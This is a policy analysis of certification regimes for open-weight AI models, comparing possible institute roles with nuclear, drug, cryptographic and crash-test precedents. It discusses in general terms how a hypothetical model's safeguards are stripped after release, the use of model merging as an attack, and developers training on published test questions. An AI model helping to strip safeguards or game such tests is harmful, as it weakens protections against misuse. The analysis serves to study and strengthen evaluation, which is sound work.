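In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a new type of reactor, called Fermi, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's own expert committee advised that there wasn't enough information to show the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. The reactor partially melted down in 1966 but released no dangerous amount of radiation outside the plant. In the mid-1960s AEC staff also updated a study of the worst possible reactor accident, found that such an accident could kill far more people than the earlier version had estimated, and did not publish the result until 1973.

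In 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave its regulatory staff their own director, but the same commissioners remained in charge of promotion and safety. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator after the split. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the AEC. A certifier that inherited CAISI's staff would keep their skills, and perhaps some of their habits.

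CAISI's conflict is milder than the AEC's, because CAISI licenses nothing and doesn't fund the companies it tests. But AEC commissioners had fixed terms and the law let a president remove them only for specific failings, whereas the White House could dismiss Burns within days. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main mission is economic growth. One suggested home is the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and security expertise. But the Department of Energy also promotes American AI, so CAISI might still have a conflict there.

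Transformer also suggests that writing CAISI into law would help insulate it from politics. It probably would, but less than it once might have. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause, though Congress had designed the commission to be independent.

### Secrecy and what a certificate could reveal

After the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to publish its expert committee's reports on reactor applications. The AEC could still ignore its experts, but others could now see when it did.

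The public currently cannot see how the American system tests AI models. The June order's hacking test is classified, and the White House did not disclose the measurements or starting date of its August framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

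If a certificate for Larch-3 rested on such a classified test, a hospital considering the model couldn't tell whether the test was relevant to virology, how hard the examiners had tried, or whether a rival had faced the same pass mark. Nor could it judge whether the test's designers were competent. The Brennan Center points out that the federal cyber security agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified test, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

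On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that a "black-box" process could also hurt American companies by pushing customers towards Chinese models, because nobody could predict when an American model might be withdrawn (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for public standards, a role for outside experts, and a way for companies to respond to the evidence and appeal.

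There is a serious case for some secrecy. A list of virology questions with marked answers would show an attacker which steps matter. Developers could also train their models on published questions and score well without making the models any safer. CAISI's PortBench, a private programming test, shows the value of holding questions back. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2's programming ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. But nobody outside the government can rerun PortBench, so Z.ai has no way to contest the result.

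Open weights strengthen the case for hiding details of a successful attack, because Larch can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Even if Larch-3 fails before release, publishing the method could help people attack similar models.

Most of this information can stay secret without hiding the basis of the verdict. The GLM-5.2 report describes the private tests, the settings and the margins of error but withholds the questions, and a certificate could do much the same.

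| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| The requirement, pass mark and rule for borderline scores | Everyone, before testing starts |
| The verdict, score, margin of error and hash of the weights | Everyone |
| The attack budget and general types of attack | Everyone |
| The dangerous questions and marked answers | Security-cleared reviewers |
| Working instructions for removing the safeguards | The developer and security-cleared reviewers |

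The certifier could also publish a hash of the secret question file before the test, so that reviewers could later confirm that nobody had swapped in easier questions for a favoured company.

The reviewers also need some independence. CAISI and AISI already work together, so each could invite the other to rerun a sample of its secret tests. A Just Security article suggests regular joint assessments with allied governments, partly because Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss as American protectionism. A reviewer from a country with no leading AI company would be even more convincing. All reviewers must be free to say publicly that they disagree with a verdict, even if they can't reveal the secret evidence behind their objection.

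## Roles an institute could hold in a certification system

Certification involves testing the model, deciding whether the result is good enough, hearing appeals and taking responsibility for mistakes. One body could do nearly all of this, or lawmakers could divide the work and give an institute such as AISI or CAISI only the parts that suit it.

Suppose Larch submits the retrained Larch-3 for a certificate. As before, it scores 8% on the virology questions, below the 10% limit, but the margin of error reaches 12%. Suppose Larch also publishes the weights, and three months later a student finds a way to strip the safeguards in two days, which raises the score to 35%. The institute's role determines what happens at each point.

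### The institute as statutory certifier

A law could make the institute the certifier and forbid Larch from publishing Larch-3 without the institute's certificate. The institute's staff would test the model and its director would decide. If the published rule required the whole margin to fall below 10%, the director would refuse to certify the model.

Larch could go to court, but British judges reviewing an official decision mainly ask whether it was lawful, rational and fair, and they would be reluctant to overrule the examiners on virology. The law would therefore also need to allow a technical appeal to experts with security clearance, who could order a new test. In this case, the panel could order a test with 1,000 questions instead of 300. If the score stayed at 8%, the margin of error would run from about 6.5% to just under 10%, and Larch-3 would pass.

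After the student's discovery, MPs would question the director and the minister, but people harmed by the model might get no compensation from either. People usually can't sue Britain's Financial Conduct Authority for damages unless it acted in bad faith, and Parliament might well protect an AI certifier the same way.

A law on AI certificates should settle whether victims of a certified model can sue the certifier and whether they can sue the developer. Otherwise, they might find that they can sue neither. In 1988 the US Supreme Court let the family of Kevan Berkovitz, a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, sue the government. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that their own rules required. If the officials had followed the rules and merely used poor judgement, the suit would probably have failed. In 2008 the court held that a patient injured by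 a burst catheter could not sue its manufacturer under state law over the design, because the FDA had approved the device.

A statutory certifier would also tend to become too cautious. Newspapers will name the official who certified a model that later helped an attacker, but hardly anyone will notice if the same official refuses to certify a harmless model.

### The institute as adviser to a regulator

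MLex reported that the regulator the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in July 2026 would have the powers over access and release. AISI is the obvious body to do its testing. Ritchie also wants regulation separate from AISI, with measures that range from better safeguards to stopping companies from building some models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists three separate gaps: powers over access, independent verification of safety claims, and a power to halt deployment. Parliament could therefore assign these roles to different bodies.

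AISI would report Larch-3's 8% result and its margin of error, and the regulator would decide. The regulator could also weigh things AISI had not measured, such as Larch's security record or whether equally capable models were already available to download. Larch could dispute the measurement with AISI and appeal the regulator's decision to a tribunal. The regulator would be accountable for accepting the risk, and AISI for any fault in the test.

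The European Union approves many medicines this way. The European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission decides whether a company may sell the drug. In July 2024 the agency advised against lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. After the company asked for a re-examination, the agency supported the drug for patients whose genes put them at lower risk of bleeding. The Commission approved it on those terms in April 2025.

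A regulator can offer fewer compromises on open weights, because it can't restrict a downloadable model to low-risk users. Any useful conditions must apply before publication. It could tell Larch to remove more virology, hold back the largest version, or first give the weights to outside researchers under contract for three months. One of the researchers might find the student's method in time for Larch to address it before publication.

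The Commission nearly always follows the agency's advice. An AI regulator with no experts of its own would probably follow AISI's just as closely, so AISI would in effect make decisions for which the regulator would be blamed. To avoid this, the regulator would have to hire people who could read AISI's reports critically, and AISI is already trying to recruit the same people.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar division for the NSA's classified hacking test under the American order of June. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. They also already have secure buildings and technical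 staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would effectively limit the influence of developers' money, but it would do less to limit the influence of the government's own aims, because the assessors would depend on the Defense Department for their budgets. The proposal also gives CAISI no models to test. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive powerful models early, but those criteria would not affect whether a model passes.

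### The institute as validator of laboratories' tests

NIST already runs a certification system in which private laboratories do the testing. Since 1995 it and a Canadian government partner have validated cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data, such as a chip in a storage drive or a software library in a phone. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of security. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a module gets its certificate:

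1. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against detailed requirements derived from the standard.
3. The laboratory sends the results to the validation programme with a signed letter recommending validation. Most manufacturers' submissions also incur a government fee.
4. Government reviewers check the documents and send comments. The laboratory replies, and does more testing if necessary.
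5. After a final review, the programme assigns a certificate number and adds the module to a public list.

Government purchasing gives companies a reason to seek the certificates. According to NIST, federal agencies in both countries accept validated modules for protecting sensitive information, and American agencies must use them when they encrypt it. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Companies can sell unvalidated modules to other customers, but many still apply for validation. On 23 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included modules from Apple, Google, Samsung and two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, so a Chinese open-weight developer might accept an American test if enough customers required it.

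Queues formed despite the use of private laboratories, because every application still goes through the government reviewers. The wait for FIPS 140-3 reviews grew from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days in May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then issued interim certificates based on a lighter review. They lasted two years instead of five and came with "reduced assurance", the testing laboratory atsec wrote in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*.

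The queue has since shrunk. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, the programme had 226 modules in process on 3 August 2026 and 196 on 22 August. By 23 November it had 183. NIST listed 174 of these individually, of which 65 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit documents, so the government reviewers did not cause all of the delay.

Reviews still take months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May, and it was still in process six months later (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000, though that estimate was made when queues were longer. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on plans to automate some of the work (Rivers, 2026, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Plans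 to Automate Cryptographic Module Validation Program*).

An AI institute could save a lot of staff time by reviewing accredited laboratories' tests instead of running its own. The hypothetical office with four teams could fully test 24 models a year. If laboratories did the tests and each review took a team two weeks, the office could handle 96. Repeating one test in six from the beginning would reduce that to about 57. If a repeat always exposed sloppy work, a laboratory that cut corners on every test would have an 84% chance of being caught within ten tests.

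Larch would hire a laboratory, which would report the 8%, and the institute would review the report. The reviewers might ask why nobody had tried merging Larch-3 with another model and tell the laboratory to try it. Larch would argue its case through the laboratory and then appeal to a panel. After the student's discovery, the laboratory, the institute and Larch could blame one another. The rules should therefore hold the laboratory responsible for skipping a required step, the institute for approving a poor method, and Larch for hiding what it knew.

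### Where cryptography is a poor guide

A NIST certificate covers a particular version of a module in a particular configuration. A bank that buys a validated module wants the encryption to work, so it leaves the module alone. But people who want to misuse an open-weight model will, as MacCarthy notes, run an altered copy, so anyone certifying Larch-3 would have to predict what strangers could turn the model into. At the higher security levels, some hardware modules must also erase their keys when somebody opens the case, and a file of weights has no comparable protection against tampering.

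Laboratories can check an encryption algorithm by running it on inputs with known correct outputs. A tamper test depends much more on the examiners' ingenuity, so two competent laboratories could reach different results.

Even so, certified encryption has failed badly. In 2017 researchers showed that chips made by Infineon generated keys that outsiders could sometimes work out. Some of the affected products had FIPS certificates. Estonia, which had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, suspended the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them. Larch, by contrast, would have no way to update copies of Larch-3 on other people's machines.

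Cryptographic products also change more slowly than AI models. NIST began validating modules to FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, and agencies could rely on certificates under the previous standard until September 2026. A manufacturer that expects to sell a module for years can accept a six-month review, but the same review would take up most of the time in which an open-weight model is among the best available.

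Purchasing rules are also less effective here than they are for encryption. A government agency buys validated encryption to protect its own data, whereas a hospital that runs Larch-3 to summarise patients' notes gains little from a safeguard that stops strangers using their own copies for virology. The hospital might still ask for a certificate if the government or its insurer required one, but it would have little reason to pay extra for a model that was harder to misuse.

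### The institute as author of test methods

An institute could write the testing methods and leave the testing to others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK Accreditation Service approve testing firms against requirements that AISI helped to write, particularly for critical national infrastructure. Government departments would get a list of suppliers, and approval would help the firms win private contracts. AISI would need a wider mandate for this, and it would have to keep supporting Inspect, its testing software, as a shared tool.

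The proposal covers buying AI systems and does not address release decisions. It would still give Britain outside firms whose competence had been checked, the kind a certifier of open weights would need.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and several other US agencies write a common scale of AI hazards within six months. Each level would have required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies to check compliance, and there would be penalties for hiding known risks.

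Companies have begun to promise outside audits. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

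The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The audits themselves have no deadline. The companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and to keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

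Auditors have also criticised the accord. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both would benefit from rules that favoured firms like theirs, but they are right that the accord leaves out these definitions.

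Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An annual audit of a company is a poor substitute for a test before each release, because a developer could publish weights in February and not face an audit until the following winter.

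Neither measure gives an institute a say over releases. The accord's four layers consist of the companies' staff, their boards and the auditors they hire. Illinois can't give duties to a federal agency, so CAISI could at most write methods that the auditors chose to follow. Good methods are still badly needed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. For open-weight models, an institute would have to add a method for attacking the safeguards, since auditors could otherwise check only controls that stop working once the weights are public.

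If Larch-3 went through such a system, an auditor would apply the institute's method and sign the certificate, and the institute might never see the model. Larch could appeal to the auditor and then complain to the accreditation body. It could also hire several auditors and publish only a passing report. If each auditor has a 20% chance of missing the student's method, and these chances are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three auditors will pass the model. A compulsory public register of every audit, with an entry made before testing begins, would expose this practice.

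The auditor would be accountable for a careless test, perhaps in court. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021, more than a decade after regulators discovered the fraud, a French appeal court found TÜV negligent. PIP paid TÜV's fees, as a developer would pay an AI auditor's.

The institute would be responsible for the method itself, so its independence would still matter. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose its constants could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. The constants came from the NSA. A laboratory that perfectly tested an implementation of the method would still have certified this weakness. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened suspicions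 that the NSA had created it deliberately, and NIST told people to stop using the method.

### The institute as a tester that only publishes

Publishing test results is closest to what the institutes do now. The institute would test Larch-3, before release if Larch agreed and afterwards if it did not, and publish the 8% result, the margin of error and the attack budget. It would not set a limit or declare a pass. Larch could add a reply to the report, and the institute would be responsible for the report's accuracy. Insurers, customers, ministers and websites that host models would decide how to respond to the results.

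Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings, can influence which cars are sold even though it has no power to block sales. In its first results, in 1997, the Rover 100 got one star out of four for protecting adults. Sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making the car within a year. But car buyers read crash ratings because they will be sitting in the car. Most of the people at risk from a stripped Larch-3 will never choose an AI model, so a bad score would put much less pressure on Larch.

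Publishing lets the institute test Heron-2 without waiting for its Chinese developer to apply. It also lets the institute respond quickly to new attacks. After the student's discovery, the institute could repeat the test and publish the 35% figure within days, without a hearing on whether to withdraw a certificate. Hosting sites would then know to remove the file, and governments would know what attackers could do.

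### What each role solves

The table assumes that lawmakers set up each role as described and that the institute stays inside government. "Not needed" means the institute could do its own part without that item, though others in the system may need it.

| Role | Authority | Access | Valid tests | Capacity | Cooperation | Independence | Problem moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory certifier | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Courts and appeal panels have to settle technical disputes |
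| Adviser to a regulator | Not needed | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | The regulator has to choose the acceptable risk and find its own experts |
| Validator of laboratories | Partly | Applicants only | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Developers put pressure on the laboratories they pay |
| Author of methods | Not needed | Not needed | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Auditors have to apply the methods honestly |
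| Tester that publishes | Not needed | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No | Hosting sites, customers and ministers have to act |

The entry under access is "Mostly" because national law has limited reach and many of the important developers are abroad. Legal powers would give an institute the weights but couldn't make a developer's engineers speak candidly, so the cooperation problem is only partly solved for the certifier and the adviser. The publishing role does badly on independence because an institute in that role can only publish reports, and the public learns nothing from it if ministers stop them, as American officials reportedly did in June 2026.

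None of these roles solves the problem of making the tests valid. A regulator, a laboratory and an auditor would all rely on the same methods of attacking safeguards, and all of them could miss the student's attack. Involving more laboratories would help if they tried different attacks, but not if the institute made them all follow one detailed method. The institute's method should set a minimum and leave part of the attack budget for examiners to use as they choose.

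An institute could hold several roles at once. NIST writes the cryptographic standard, accredits the laboratories and helps to issue the certificates. That gives it more power over the process than the Federation of American Scientists wants the NSA to have over its hacking test, but NIST's arrangement is easier to defend because the standard is public and outside laboratories do the measuring. Publishing results is harder to combine with validating them. An institute that had certified Larch-3 in March would find it awkward to announce in June that a student had broken it, so a different body should retest certified models.
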